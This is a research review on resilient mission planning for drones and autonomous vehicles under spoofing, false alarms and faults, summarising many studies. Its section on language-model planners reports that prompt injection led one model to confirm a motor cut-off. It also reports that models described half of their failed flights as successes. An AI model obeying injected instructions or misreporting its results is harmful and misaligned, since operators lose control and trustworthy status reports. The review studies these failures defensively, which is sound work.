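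*Safety Constrained Multi-UAV Time Coordination* applies the escape planner to three simulated drones that must reach their destinations at the same time. Each drone follows a virtual target that moves along its path, and the drones tell each other how far along their targets are. Normally a target covers 1/1,200 of the path per step. A target slows down if its drone falls behind or if it is ahead of the other targets, but it never moves backwards.

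With the paper's settings, a target that is 10 percentage points ahead of a second target and level with a third slows to 40% of its normal speed. If it is 10 points ahead of both, it stops and waits.

Each drone follows a target that normally waits for it. During an attack, this waiting would keep the drone near the spoofer, so Wan and colleagues switch it off for the attacked drone. Its target then moves on and draws the drone away, while the other drones adjust their speeds to match. In simulations with spoofer ranges from 15 to 70, the attacked drone left in time and all three drones arrived together. But the drones needed working radio links to share their progress, and a military spoofer may well jam those too.

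### Training recovery to respect the mission's rules

A drone escaping a spoofer may fly through a no-fly zone or too close to a building. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) trains software to control a vehicle during a sensor attack without breaking its mission's rules. It expresses 12 such rules in a formal language for conditions that change over time. One requires the vehicle to stay more than 5 metres from obstacles, and another to pass within 5 metres of each waypoint in a given period. Others limit its speed, altitude and distance from the route.

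Dash and colleagues trained the software by reinforcement learning. They first used a reward of 1 for each rule the vehicle obeyed and 0 for each it broke. Even without attacks, the vehicles still committed about 25% of the possible violations. They then switched to a graded reward that depends on the vehicle's margin. For the obstacle rule, the reward becomes negative within 5 metres of an obstacle and falls further as the vehicle gets closer. Vehicles trained with the graded reward broke no rules in attack-free simulations.

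In a second stage of training, an opposing program learned when to attack and how strongly. Falsified readings could take too many values for training on all of them to be practical, so the software replaces the readings from a compromised sensor with estimates based on trusted earlier data and a model of the vehicle. It keeps the readings from the other sensors. It relies on separate programs to detect the attack and identify the compromised sensor.

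In simulations with a quadcopter and a ground rover, Dash and colleagues compared SpecGuard with five earlier recovery methods. They counted a recovery as successful if the vehicle came within 5 metres of its final waypoint without crashing or stalling.

| Result in simulation | SpecGuard | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered, overt attacks | 92.1% | 37.5–46% |
| Recovered, stealthy attacks | 90.4% | 17–43% |
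| Rules broken, overt attacks | 13.5% | 66.8–79.1% |
| Rules broken, stealthy attacks | 14.8% | 69.5–90% |

The last two rows give the share of the attacker's intended violations that happened. This comparison favours SpecGuard, because the earlier methods were not designed to follow the rules. On recovery rate, which is a fairer test, SpecGuard still did about twice as well as the best of the others. When Dash and colleagues kept the corrected readings but gave control back to the ordinary controller, the recovery rate fell to 45.8%. The improvement therefore came largely from the trained controller.

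Under attack, missions using SpecGuard took 3.2% to 6.9% longer than attack-free runs, though attacks on the barometer caused no delay. The comparison with earlier methods does not cover delay. An attack on satellite positioning and the gyroscope together raised the share of broken rules to 24%.

In 2024, Dash and colleagues also ran 20 missions each on a real Tarot 650 drone and Aion R1 rover. The drone recovered in 18 missions (90%) with a 6.7% delay, and the rover recovered in all 20 with a 5.9% delay. Neither crashed. With so few missions, the drone's true recovery rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The attack was code that altered the readings between the sensors and the control loop, so the tests did not show how a receiver or gyroscope would behave under real interference.

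SpecGuard changes the vehicle's commands but not its mission plan. It receives no report of remaining control authority or position uncertainty, and it cannot drop a waypoint that has become too dangerous to reach. In the 8% of overt attacks where recovery failed in simulation, the vehicle avoided a collision but did not get close enough to its target, and a mission planner could have assigned it an easier target.

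### Planning for vehicles that do not come back

Sometimes the planner has to accept the risk of losing a vehicle. Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026), in *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, simulated a fleet that must survey a whole area and bring the data back to base. A map gives the probability of losing a vehicle in each cell. The vehicles cannot communicate in flight, so the base can detect a loss only when a vehicle fails to return.

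With three vehicles, they compared three ways of covering nine waypoints:

- The "efficient" plan divides the waypoints among the vehicles, and all three have to return. Their chances of returning are 73%, 96% and 97%, which gives a 68% chance of success.
- The "robust" plan sends every vehicle to every waypoint by a different route, and only one has to return. Each has about a 71% chance, so the mission succeeds 98% of the time.
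- The "resilient" plan starts like the efficient one, then sends the survivors out again to cover whatever is missing. It also succeeds 98% of the time.

Each added vehicle makes the efficient plan less likely to succeed, because one more vehicle has to survive. With seven vehicles, its chance of success falls to 64%, while the resilient and robust plans exceed 99.9%. On ten altered versions of the map, with fleets of five or six, the resilient plan lost an average of 0.7 to 0.8 vehicles, compared with 1.8 to 2.7 for the robust plan. However, the simulations did not include the time needed to recharge and reprogram the surviving vehicles, or the possibility that the enemy would learn the routes.

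These figures also hold only if losses are independent, and they would not be if one spoofer covered the whole area. If there is a 5% chance that it diverts every vehicle, no fleet can have more than a 95% chance of success. Errors in the map can also increase the number of vehicles needed. When Gaiewski and colleagues changed the risk in each cell by up to 2 percentage points, the robust plan needed five or six vehicles instead of four to reach 99%.

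The planner in this study received no margin reports from the vehicles. If it had, it could have sent a vehicle with a weak motor to a safer waypoint. The chance of surviving a return trip is 99.6% for the safest waypoint on the map and about 73% for the most dangerous.

### Dropping goals as time runs out

Mondal, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Aerial–Ground Vehicle Collaboration*, do feed a margin back to the planner. Their drone visits a series of places and meets a ground robot to recharge. It can fly for 100 seconds, but the planner budgets for 90. Whenever an action runs late, software subtracts the time already flown from the 90 seconds and checks the plan against what is left:

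1. If the drone and the robot can still reach the agreed meeting point in time, the plan stands.
2. Otherwise, the software drops goals from the end of the drone's route until both can reach a meeting point, which may be a new one.
3. If that fails, it raises the budget to 95 seconds and tries again.
4. If there is still no solution, the drone lands where it is and the robot drives to it.

In one simulated flight planned for 88 seconds, the first leg ran late and the original meeting point became unreachable. The software dropped one goal and chose a new meeting point. After another delay, it dropped a second goal but kept that meeting point. During a flight, the software only removes goals, which prevents it from alternating between plans. At the next meeting, the main planner includes the goals that remain.

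Mondal and colleagues tested the software in simulation with gusts of wind, noisy satellite positions and a drone that flew 15% slower than planned. Among flights planned to last more than 80 seconds, the share that exceeded the 90-second budget fell from 83.33% without replanning to 20.00% with it.

None of these disturbances was an attack, and the test made failure without replanning very likely, because an 80-second flight takes 94 seconds at 85% of the planned speed. The paper does not give the number of flights, and the percentages could come from as few as five flights out of six and one out of five. The result shows that dropping goals helps when a drone is consistently slow, but it is weak evidence of how often it helps.

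In a separate field trial on a 50-by-50-metre site, the real drone and robot visited six places in two flights without exceeding the budget. A person landed the drone on the robot, and the recharging was simulated. The planner ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi, so jamming that link would have stopped the replanning. The system also depends on accurate satellite positioning. If a false position made a drone flying at 5 metres per second appear 50 metres closer to its meeting point than it was, the planner would overestimate its spare time by ten seconds.

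### The whole loop under attack

A vehicle under attack has to measure its margin, pass it to the planner and carry out a plan that keeps the vehicle inside the envelope. Each of these studies covers part of this process.

| Study | Margin passed to the planner | Change of plan | Disturbance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Escape time | Route out of the spoofer's range | False satellite positions | Simulation |
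| Dash and colleagues | None | None, only new commands | False readings added in software | Simulation and vehicle tests |
| Gaiewski and colleagues | None | New routes for surviving vehicles | Random losses | Simulation |
| Mondal and colleagues | Remaining flight time | Dropped goals, new meeting point or landing | Wind, noise and low speed | Simulation and a separate field trial |

None of the four studies tested the complete loop on a real vehicle against real false signals. Wan and colleagues come closest. Their planner uses a calculated margin to plan a new route during an attack, but they tested it only in simulation and against an obvious attack. They also did not combine the attack with a loss of control authority, which could make the planned escape route impossible to fly. Dash and colleagues tested real vehicles, but their system did not report a margin or replan the mission.

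The gap partly reflects what researchers have chosen to study. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 30 papers published between 2014 and 2023 and found far less work on recovery than on detection. It defines recovery as returning the physical state to a preset target, such as a car parked on the hard shoulder. Under that definition, software can succeed without checking whether the target still makes sense.

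Testing is also difficult. Dash and colleagues added their attacks in software because real signal injection is hard to carry out, and the earlier defences they cite were tested the same way. To test escape time directly, researchers would broadcast counterfeit signals to a drone on a closed range and have the drone calculate how long it had to leave. An independent tracking system could then show whether the position error stayed within the limit for that long, and whether the drone got out in time.

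## Can an attacker exploit the feedback or corrupt the planner?

If a planner retreats whenever its margin shrinks, an attacker needs only a convincing false warning to stop a mission. The warning triggers the vehicle's own safety rules, so the attacker doesn't have to overpower the motors or push the vehicle out of its envelope. The escape controller has this weakness, since anyone who can set off its spoofing alarm can make the drone leave its route.

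The harm depends on what the attacker wants. One false alarm can end a mission, and a series of them can steer a vehicle along a path the attacker chose. A false report of a healthy margin keeps the vehicle on a route it should abandon. Some defences against one of these attacks make another easier.

### False alarms that end a mission

The survey *SoK* (2019) lists attacks in which false satellite positions made a drone register as inside a no-fly zone, so its own rules forced it to land. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) found that a DJI drone's controller accepted false positions indoors, where no genuine signals reached it. However, the study concluded that DJI had fixed the weakness that earlier research exploited.

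An attacker can stop a self-driving car without faking any signal. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched three planners from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware for cases where harmless objects, such as boxes or parked bicycles beside the road, made the car stop or fail to reach its destination. In simulation, they found nine flaws. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

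One of the flaws came from a fixed safety buffer. Apollo's planner kept 0.4 metres from every obstacle on either side, including those outside the lane. It therefore counted a 2.9-metre gap between two objects as 2.1 metres and declared the lane blocked for a car 2.11 metres wide, even though the car would have fit with a slightly smaller buffer. A planner that slowed down as the gap narrowed would have got through.

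The main defence is to require independent evidence before a disruptive retreat. Suppose each of two independent detectors raises a false alarm on 1% of flights and misses 10% of attacks. If the drone retreats only when both agree, false alarms fall to 0.01% of flights, but missed attacks rise to 19%. An attacker who wants to force a retreat must now trigger both detectors, but one who wants to stay hidden has to evade only one. It therefore makes sense to match the response to the evidence, so that one alarm could make the drone slow down and keep farther from obstacles, which it can easily undo, and only two could make it land.

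### Scares that herd a vehicle

Crewed aircraft show how false warnings can move a vehicle. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that queries nearby aircraft by radio for their positions and advises the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* that false signals could make phantom aircraft appear and trigger this advice. It knew of no mitigation. A second weakness, which lets an attacker silence the advice, has a fix. Researchers had demonstrated both only in the laboratory, and CISA considered attacks outside it unlikely.

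False alerts reached real flights within weeks, apparently by accident. On 1 March 2025, at least a dozen flights near Reagan National Airport in Washington received them, and some crews aborted their landings. US officials blamed interference from counter-drone tests by the Secret Service and the Navy (Shepardson, *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*). The Secret Service denied involvement (Flying, *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*). Two lawmakers counted ten avoidance advisories and three aborted landings (C-UAS Hub, *Senior US lawmakers allege improper C-UAS usage risked American lives*).

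Avoiding a phantom aircraft can also create a real conflict. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) describes two pairs of aircraft, each given sound advice for its own encounter. An aircraft from one pair climbs while one from the other descends, which puts them on a collision course with less time to react.

Repeated phantoms can push a drone far off course if the planner draws a new route from wherever the drone is after each one. If each phantom makes the drone sidestep by 20 metres, ten on the same side can move it 200 metres. If the planner instead returns the drone to its original route each time, the drone is never more than 20 metres off, provided that it gets back before the next phantom appears. A cap on the total deviation also helps. If the drone hovers or lands once it is 60 metres off its original route, it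 can still fail its mission, but the attacker cannot choose where it goes.

Limiting how often plans change is riskier, because an attacker can use up the allowance with false alarms before a real danger arrives. Human pilots behave much like a planner with such a limit. In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) gave 30 airline pilots repeated false collision warnings in a flight simulator. Eventually 26 pilots turned the alert level down, starting after an average of 4.5 avoidance advisories, and 11 of those put the system on standby, where it gives no warnings. Six pilots changed course to avoid the nonexistent aircraft, and two flew back to the departure airport.

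False ground-proximity warnings had a similar effect. Twenty of the 30 pilots aborted their first landing, but only one of those 20 aborted the second, and 11 switched the warning system off. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks, so real crews might take longer to stop believing the alarms. A limit on replanning should therefore apply only to goals and routes, never to the safety filter.

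### False positions from other drones

Small drones in US airspace must broadcast their identity, position and velocity in unencrypted Remote ID messages. Many lack a reliable sensor for detecting other aircraft, so their planners can use these messages to avoid collisions. A hostile drone that broadcasts a false position makes an aircraft appear where there is none and conceals its own location.

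*Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues, 2026) simulates Remote ID spoofing over a square kilometre of city. Between 4 and 16 delivery drones shared the airspace with one hostile drone, which flew in a straight line and broadcast a position that was always off by the same amount. The defence compares the reported position with the strength of the radio signal. At least four drones have to receive the signal because a ground station must work out four unknowns, the transmitter's power and its three position coordinates. The station tracks the hostile drone and broadcasts an ellipsoid around its estimated position, which the planners treat as a region to avoid.

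Webb and colleagues ran each case 30 times with this planner and 30 times with one that treated every broadcast as true. They counted a near-collision whenever two aircraft came within 50 metres of each other.

| Delivery drones | Trusting planner: all near-collisions (with the hostile drone) | Spoofing-aware planner: all near-collisions (with the hostile drone) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27 (0.00) | 0.30 (0.03) |
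| 8 | 1.93 (0.73) | 1.73 (0.10) |
| 12 | 4.93 (1.40) | 4.07 (0.37) |
| 16 | 8.97 (2.20) | 7.00 (0.23) |

These are averages per run. With 16 delivery drones, near-collisions with the hostile drone fell by almost 90%, but the delivery drones came too close to one another as often as before. With four, the new planner had nine near-collisions in 30 runs and the trusting planner had eight, although the paper's text reports a reduction in every scenario.

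In Webb and colleagues' results, the ellipsoid was smallest relative to the error in the hostile drone's estimated position when the planner had the least information. With four delivery drones, the typical position error was 334 metres, but the ellipsoid's largest radius averaged only 82 metres, and the hostile drone was inside it 48% of the time. With 16, the error was 64 metres, the radius 88 metres and the share 84%. Webb and colleagues also expect the method to fail safely, because a poor position estimate should enlarge the ellipsoid, but these results count against that.

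The added computation is small. With 16 drones, the ground station needed about 15 milliseconds for each update, and it updated four times a second. This excludes computation by the planners on the drones. The simulation triggered the spoofing alert automatically after five seconds, so it did not test how quickly or reliably the defence would notice an attack. Webb and colleagues also did not measure how far phantoms pushed the drones off their routes, which is what matters for herding.

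The defence also creates a new message to protect, the ground station's broadcast. If an attacker could forge it, every planner would avoid whatever region the attacker chose. A digital signature would stop that forgery, but signing Remote ID messages would prove only who sent them, so a registered drone could still sign a false position.

### Planning with a falsified map

Maps can mislead a planner in the same two ways, by showing obstacles that do not exist or leaving out ones that do. *Secure Minimum Time Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty* (Ivanov and Campbell, 2018) deals with missing obstacles. Its planner looks for the fastest route on which the robot could still avoid an obstacle missing from the map.

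It does this by calculating the reactive set, which contains every place the robot might pass through while it stops or swerves. For a car on a straight road, that is its stopping distance. Let *S*ᵣ(*τ*) be the reactive set at time *τ*, and *S*ₛ(*t*) the area that the sensors cover at time *t*. The planner requires

*S*ᵣ(*τ*) ⊆ the union of *S*ₛ(*t*) for all *t* up to *τ*.

The robot must therefore have seen all the space it might need before it needs it. The reactive set must also avoid mapped obstacles. Ivanov and Campbell proved that a robot following these rules will not hit the first unmapped obstacle it meets. If a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared but sees only 9 metres of clear road before a bend, these rules limit its speed to √(2 × 8 × 9) = 12 metres per second.

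In a 2018 simulation, an ordinary planner chose a 1.67-second route that cut close to a corner, and the robot hit an unmapped obstacle behind it. The secure planner chose a 2.50-second route with a wider, slower turn, and the robot stopped in time. The secure planner needed 55 to 100 seconds to compute its route, far too long for use on the move, while the ordinary planner needed 12 to 25. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray's 2026 planner uses a neural network to address the same difficulty, recomputing its envelope as a simulated robot discovers obstacles.

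The proof assumes that the obstacles do not move and that nobody has tampered with the sensors or controls. Ivanov and Campbell leave out invented obstacles because they do not endanger the robot. An invented wall poses no collision risk, but an attacker can use it to steer the robot, just as they could use a phantom aircraft. The robot deletes the wall from its map if it sees open space there, but if its planner takes a detour early, the robot may never look.

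### False reports of a healthy margin

A planner can also receive falsely reassuring information. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) studied the effects of briefly disturbing the power supply of a drone's flight controller, which would normally require physical access. In one scenario, the battery had reached its emergency level and the drone should have landed at once. In simulation, 1,363 of 26,976 disturbances (about 5%) led to a different outcome. In bench tests, the most common results of a successful disturbance were only a warning or no response.

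Ordinary software faults can have the same effect. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots. They confirmed 105 previously unknown flaws by testing in simulation and checking by hand. In one, a drone told to pause switched its displayed mode to "hold" but kept flying towards the next waypoint. An operator or planner that relied on the displayed mode would treat the drone as stopped.

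Authentication prevents an attacker from forging or altering a margin report on its way to the planner. Each report also needs a time and a sequence number, or an attacker could replay an old report of a safe margin. The planner also needs a rule for missing reports. If the last report gave a margin of 12 metres, shrinking by 4 metres per second, the planner should assume that only 4 metres remain after two seconds without a new report. However, this lets an attacker force a retreat by jamming the reports, which brings back the first problem.

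As with sensor readings, a valid signature does not guarantee that the reported margin is correct, but the planner can catch some errors by comparing the margin with how the vehicle behaves. For example, if a drone reports full braking strength but slows at half the expected rate, its reported margin is wrong.

### Fallbacks that are safe when nothing is wrong

Since no detector is perfect, a fallback will sometimes start for no reason or because an attacker triggered it. This should not leave the vehicle worse off. Liang and colleagues found that PX4 does not always meet this standard. If an operator moved the drone's home position into a no-fly zone during a flight, a later command to return home could send the drone there. In another case, a drone in a narrow corridor between two no-fly zones drifted into one of them. The recovery rule pushed it into the other, which triggered the rule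 again, and the drone went back and forth until someone intervened.

Neither case required an attack, but an attacker who knows of such a flaw only needs to trigger the fallback. *SoK* also lists a drone's return home as a time when false satellite signals can divert it, so a fallback that depends on a suspect signal is a poor choice.

A planner can reduce this risk by checking each fallback before it is needed, and again whenever the map, the fences or the home position changes. PX4 did not reliably recheck after such changes. It checked a mission when the operator uploaded it, but could keep flying the old route after the operator added a no-fly zone across it. Keeping a safe fallback restricts every flight, including those without an attack, because the drone must carry spare battery, stay near landing sites and avoid places where its only way out is through another danger.

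### Planners built on language models

Some experimental planners use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn a plain-language request into drone commands. The model can misunderstand the request or follow malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) therefore treats the model as an untrusted commander. A server between the model and the autopilot works much like a simple safety filter, checking every command against limits on height and speed and against a geofence, a boundary that the drone may not cross.

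In the main simulations, eleven models received an order to fly a drone to a point 50 kilometres away, well outside the fence. Each model received the order five times on each of two autopilots. The model declined in 48 of the 110 trials. In the other 62, it issued the command and the server rejected it. With an older server that had no fence, the drone left the permitted area in 9 of 30 trials.

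A safeguard that relied on the model failed. Before a dangerous command such as cutting the motors, the server sent the model a warning with a one-time code and carried out the command only if the model returned the code. Under prompt injection, one model returned the code in all ten of its main trials, cutting the motors of a simulated drone that was on the ground. The same model refused every time when its step-by-step reasoning was switched on. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend sending the confirmation through a channel that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button for the operator, but they have not built such a channel.

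The 62 refusals are good evidence that the server refuses a distant target, but every trial used the same one, so they reveal little about subtler violations. The fence is two-dimensional, although a separate limit covers height. Only five refusals occurred on real aircraft in flight, and all the scored real flights took place inside netted cages. The server also cannot stop a command that reaches the autopilot by another route. It needs correct telemetry too, because if false satellite signals shift the drone's reported position, the server will check the fence against the wrong place.

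Language models are also unreliable at reporting the margin. The models reported half of the 124 failed flights as successes, and one reported its mission complete alongside a position 1,209 metres from the launch point. Their typical response time is between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, but individual responses have no upper time limit. Some models would therefore use up the 1.5 seconds allowed for a response in the worked margin budget before issuing a command. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that emergency stops and mission status should come from ordinary software beneath the model.

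### Detecting altered orders in flight

A fence cannot catch a false waypoint that lies inside it. In *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones*, Tufekci and Tunc (2026) built a detector for orders that make no sense in context, such as a command to land during take-off. It runs on the drone's mission computer and examines messages in batches of 20, along with the drone's current and previous stages of flight. A neural network classifies each batch as normal or as one of four attacks: false satellite signals, altered commands, replayed commands or a flood of messages.

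The detector takes about a quarter of a second to respond. Tufekci and Tunc report an accuracy of 98.08%, but the test was probably much weaker than that figure suggests. An undertrained version of the network scored 80.77%, and its other scores match those of software that always gives the same answer, so about 81% of the test examples must have belonged to one class. The two percentages equal 51 and 42 out of 52, which suggests a very small test. The final network's reported precision, 96.2%, is also so low for that accuracy that the network must have missed all or nearly all the examples of at least one class.

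All the data came from one home-built drone and less than two hours of flight. On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer common on such drones, the detector used 3.5 of the 4 processor cores and raised power consumption from 2.75 to about 5 watts.

False alarms matter because the detector can drop a suspicious command and order the drone to return or land. At the message rate in the tests, it makes about 15 decisions a second. If one decision in a thousand were a false alarm, the drone would be wrongly ordered to return or land about once a minute. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce these errors but delay the response. Signing each message and including a counter is a simpler defense against replayed commands, because the drone can then reject any order it has already received. The detector is more useful when the attacker controls the ground station and can sign new orders.

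### What must stay trustworthy

The vehicle can stay safe even if an attacker corrupts the planner, because a sound safety filter can still reject the planner's unsafe commands. The worst result should be a failed mission. The link that carries the margin reports can also be unreliable, as long as the planner can detect forged reports and respond safely when reports stop arriving.

The feedback needs at least one measurement relevant to the safety limit that the attacker cannot falsify. For a limit such as a border, that means an occasional trustworthy position fix. Without one, most of the drones diverted over the Baltic would have received a distance to the border measured from the wrong position, even if the margin report had been authenticated.

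The software that turns measurements into a margin, its clock, the filter and the fallback must also be sound, and they should run separately from the planner, on a computer that it cannot reprogram. The actuators must keep enough control authority to carry out commands from the filter and the fallback.

A designer can also make the feedback depend less on alarms by having the planner count the escape time from the last trustworthy fix, whether or not a detector has found anything wrong. An attacker could not stop that count by avoiding detection, or speed it up with a false alarm. But on a long flight without such a fix, the drone would have to turn back even if nobody was attacking it.

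## How do designers and operators use the margin before and during a mission?

People have to choose rules that suit the mission, mostly before take-off. It makes sense for a delivery drone to turn back if it goes too long without a trustworthy position fix, but a search drone that did the same might never reach the missing person. Designers decide which failures would ruin the mission, and regulators decide how much space the drone needs around its route. During the flight, an operator may have only seconds to judge whether an alarm is real.

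### Working back from the mission

In mission-centred security analysis, analysts start from what the mission must achieve and work out how the vehicle must behave to achieve it. They then identify the components that would disrupt that behaviour if an attacker compromised them. The more common approach is to put standard protections, such as firewalls and encryption, around the whole system, whatever its purpose.

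*MISSION AWARE* (Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a small reconnaissance drone. People playing the commanders, designers and analysts first agreed on a ranked list of losses they could not accept. The worst was harm to troops caused by missing or wrong pictures from the drone. Losing the drone itself mattered little, because it was small and carried nothing secret.

The analysts then listed the hazards that could lead to each loss and the control actions that could cause each hazard, including actions that come too late or last too long. They set a constraint on each action. For example, the control surfaces may move only on authentic commands from the flight controller. Finally, they linked everything in a graph that shows the path from each component to the losses it could cause. The satellite receiver, the radio and the camera stood out as critical. The same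 drone might have different critical components on another mission.

The example is a model that was never flown, and it shows how easily such an analysis can miss a link. The participants considered the satellite receiver critical because a picture is of little use without the right location. But the published analysis has no path from a false position to a wrongly located picture. Its only paths from the receiver lead to losing control of the drone in a bad place, which the participants had ranked lower.

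Requiring authentic commands would not stop spoofing, just as signing sensor readings would not. A stronger constraint would be on the margin, such as requiring that the drone can always turn away before the border, even with the largest position error an attacker could hide. Designers can test this constraint numerically, and it also helps them decide which sensors to protect first.

### Testing responses under water

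*Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Siil, 2021) presents DESCRETE, a simulator that can inject faults and imitate the effects of cyber attacks. The test case is a fictional company that wants to replace its piloted tourist submarines with autonomous ones. Because the submarines carry passengers, a faulty one cannot simply shut down and wait. The main software starts to steer away when another craft comes within a warning distance. If the other craft comes closer than a shorter minimum separation, a separate "resilience module", similar to the Simplex design, takes over.

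The collision-avoidance experiments measured how much room the design needs when everything works. They included no faults or attacks, and every craft knew exactly where the others were. Four craft, each 2.45 metres long with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, toured ten sights in each of 100 layouts. Siil tried five warning distances, then corrected an error in the treatment of the craft's length and repeated the tests. The table shows the shortest warning distance in each set of tests.

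| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Warning distance | 6 m | 8.45 m |
| Minimum separation | 2.4 m | 4.85 m |
| Room between the two | 3.6 m | 3.6 m |
| Tours that broke the minimum | 6 of 100 | 22 of 100 |

The main change between the two sets was that the minimum separation doubled. Siil attributes the increase partly to reduced room for manoeuvre, but that room was 3.6 metres in both sets. When Siil reran the 22 tours and had the craft either go home or carry on after the breach, it never came closer than 2.97 metres to another craft, so none of these reruns would have broken the first set's limit. With the four longer warning distances, there was one breach in 800 runs.

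A longer warning distance can also prevent a craft from completing its mission in full. At 30 metres, one craft spent so long avoiding the others that it had to skip sights to get back within an hour. An undisturbed tour takes 21 minutes on average.

Siil compared three responses to a breach. Stopping and surfacing scored zero out of 100, but only because any tour that does not return its passengers to a pier scores zero. Going home scored between 0 and 75, and continuing the tour scored between 48 and 99. Stopping was not always the safest choice, because another craft might be on course to pass behind the one that stops. Continuing led to further breaches in three tours, one of them about half a metre from possible contact.

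Craft would need to stay much farther apart to allow for an attack on their position data. If each of two craft had a hidden error of 3 metres, they could be 6 metres closer than they calculated, which is more than the minimum separation in the table.

### Turning the margin into a map

Drone regulators express a similar margin as areas on a map. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), published by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) sets out ten steps for showing that a flight is safe enough. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) added this version to the EU's official guidance.

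The flight geography is the space where the drone should normally fly. The contingency volume surrounds it and gives the drone room to recover from an abnormal situation and return. According to *SORA risk assessment*, guidance from the Finnish authority Traficom, these two areas must allow for delays and for errors in navigation, flying and maps. EU Drone Port explains that a drone in the contingency volume still counts as under control. The ground risk buffer lies outside both areas and allows for a drone that leaves the contingency volume and comes down. Under the simplest rule, the buffer is as wide as the drone's height above the ground.

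Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator* uses a formula from the German authority for the width of the contingency volume:

width = *S*GPS + *S*pos + *S*map + *vt* + *v*²/(2*g* tan *φ*).

The first three terms are the errors in satellite position, position-holding and the map. The speed is *v*, the reaction time is *t*, *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared, and *φ* is the angle to which the drone tilts to brake. This tilt brakes the drone at *g* tan *φ*, so the last term is the stopping distance. The drone that flies at 10 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared would tilt by about 22 degrees. The error and reaction-time figures below are assumptions.

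| Part of the contingency volume | Width |
|---|---|
| Satellite position error | 3.0 m |
| Position-holding error | 3.0 m |
| Map error | 1.0 m |
| Reaction time of 1 second | 10.0 m |
| Braking | 12.5 m |
| **Total** | **29.5 m** |

In the worked attack budget, the same drone needed 49.7 metres to stop, so it would overshoot this contingency volume by about 20 metres. A designer could put the attacked values into the formula instead, with weaker braking, a longer reaction time and a hidden position error. Applicants in the UK already have to explain how they determined the size of each area, according to the CAA's *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area*. (The CAA is the UK's Civil Aviation Authority.)

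No practical margin is wide enough to protect against counterfeit satellite signals that can shift a drone's apparent position by kilometres. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*, note that most small drones navigate by satellite alone, including for geofencing and returning home. False signals can therefore disable both the geofence and the return-home function. Flight restrictions can also change while a drone is in the air, for example around a large crowd. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, found few ways to enforce such changes on a compromised drone.

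### What the cyber rules require

SORA also assigns each operation an assurance level from I to VI, each with a maximum rate of losing control. One overall target is less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. These rates do not apply under attack, because a drone that loses control once in 10,000 hours of normal flying could lose it on every flight past a spoofer.

JARUS covers cyber security in a separate extension, which moved into SORA 2.5 unchanged, according to Unmanned Airspace. The UK's CAA adapted it in *Guidance on Cyber Safety Objectives for Specific Category Operations* (2025), which is part of the accepted way of complying with the UK's version of SORA. The requirements for the operator's own organisation become stricter as the assurance level rises.

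| Assurance level | Examples of what the operator must have |
|---|---|
| II | Senior sponsor, security policy, training, flight logs that include security events |
| III | Regular refresher training, encrypted hard drives, electronic logs protected against tampering |
| IV to VI | Dedicated cyber safety manager, independent audits, recognised security accreditation |

These are reasonable precautions, and the logs could help an operator detect a drone whose brakes or motors respond less than they should. But an operator could meet these organisational requirements without calculating how far the drone would travel after an attacker took over a motor. The ten SORA steps do not specifically require that figure. Their closest equivalent to a measured margin is the contingency volume, and its formula has no term for an attack. The CAA has separate objectives for the drone's design, its radio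 link and outside services.

### Can people spot a false position?

An operator with a live camera view can check the drone's position without relying on the satellite signal. If the map shows the drone over a river but the camera shows a car park, the position on the map is wrong. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea in a simulation at Duke University.

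The 36 participants each flew two 18-minute missions, one with three drones and one with six. When an alert named a drone that might be under attack, they compared its camera view with its position on the map. Nearly half the alerts were false alarms. Participants also had to steer the drones around hazards and count road junctions.

| Type of alert | Judged correctly | Judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
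| Real attack | 78% | 22% |
| False alarm | 84% | 16% |

Twelve participants lost at least one drone to an attack. Having six drones instead of three made no measurable difference to how well participants judged the alerts, but the drones took more than three times as much damage from hazards. Participants who spent longer on the alerts were right less often. This may be because difficult cases take longer, so telling people to hurry would not necessarily help.

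The attacks were fairly obvious. Each one turned the drone by 30 to 60 degrees, and the alert came 10 to 20 seconds later. A stealthy attack might cause only a slight drift and no alert, so these results do not show how often people would notice one unprompted.

In service, most alerts would probably be false. If only one in 100 were real and people judged them as they did at Duke, then out of 10,000 alerts they would correctly confirm 78 attacks and mistake 1,584 false alarms for attacks. Only about 5% of their confirmations would be right. The checks would still prevent 84% of the needless retreats, but would miss 22 of the 100 real attacks.

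### When to ask the operator

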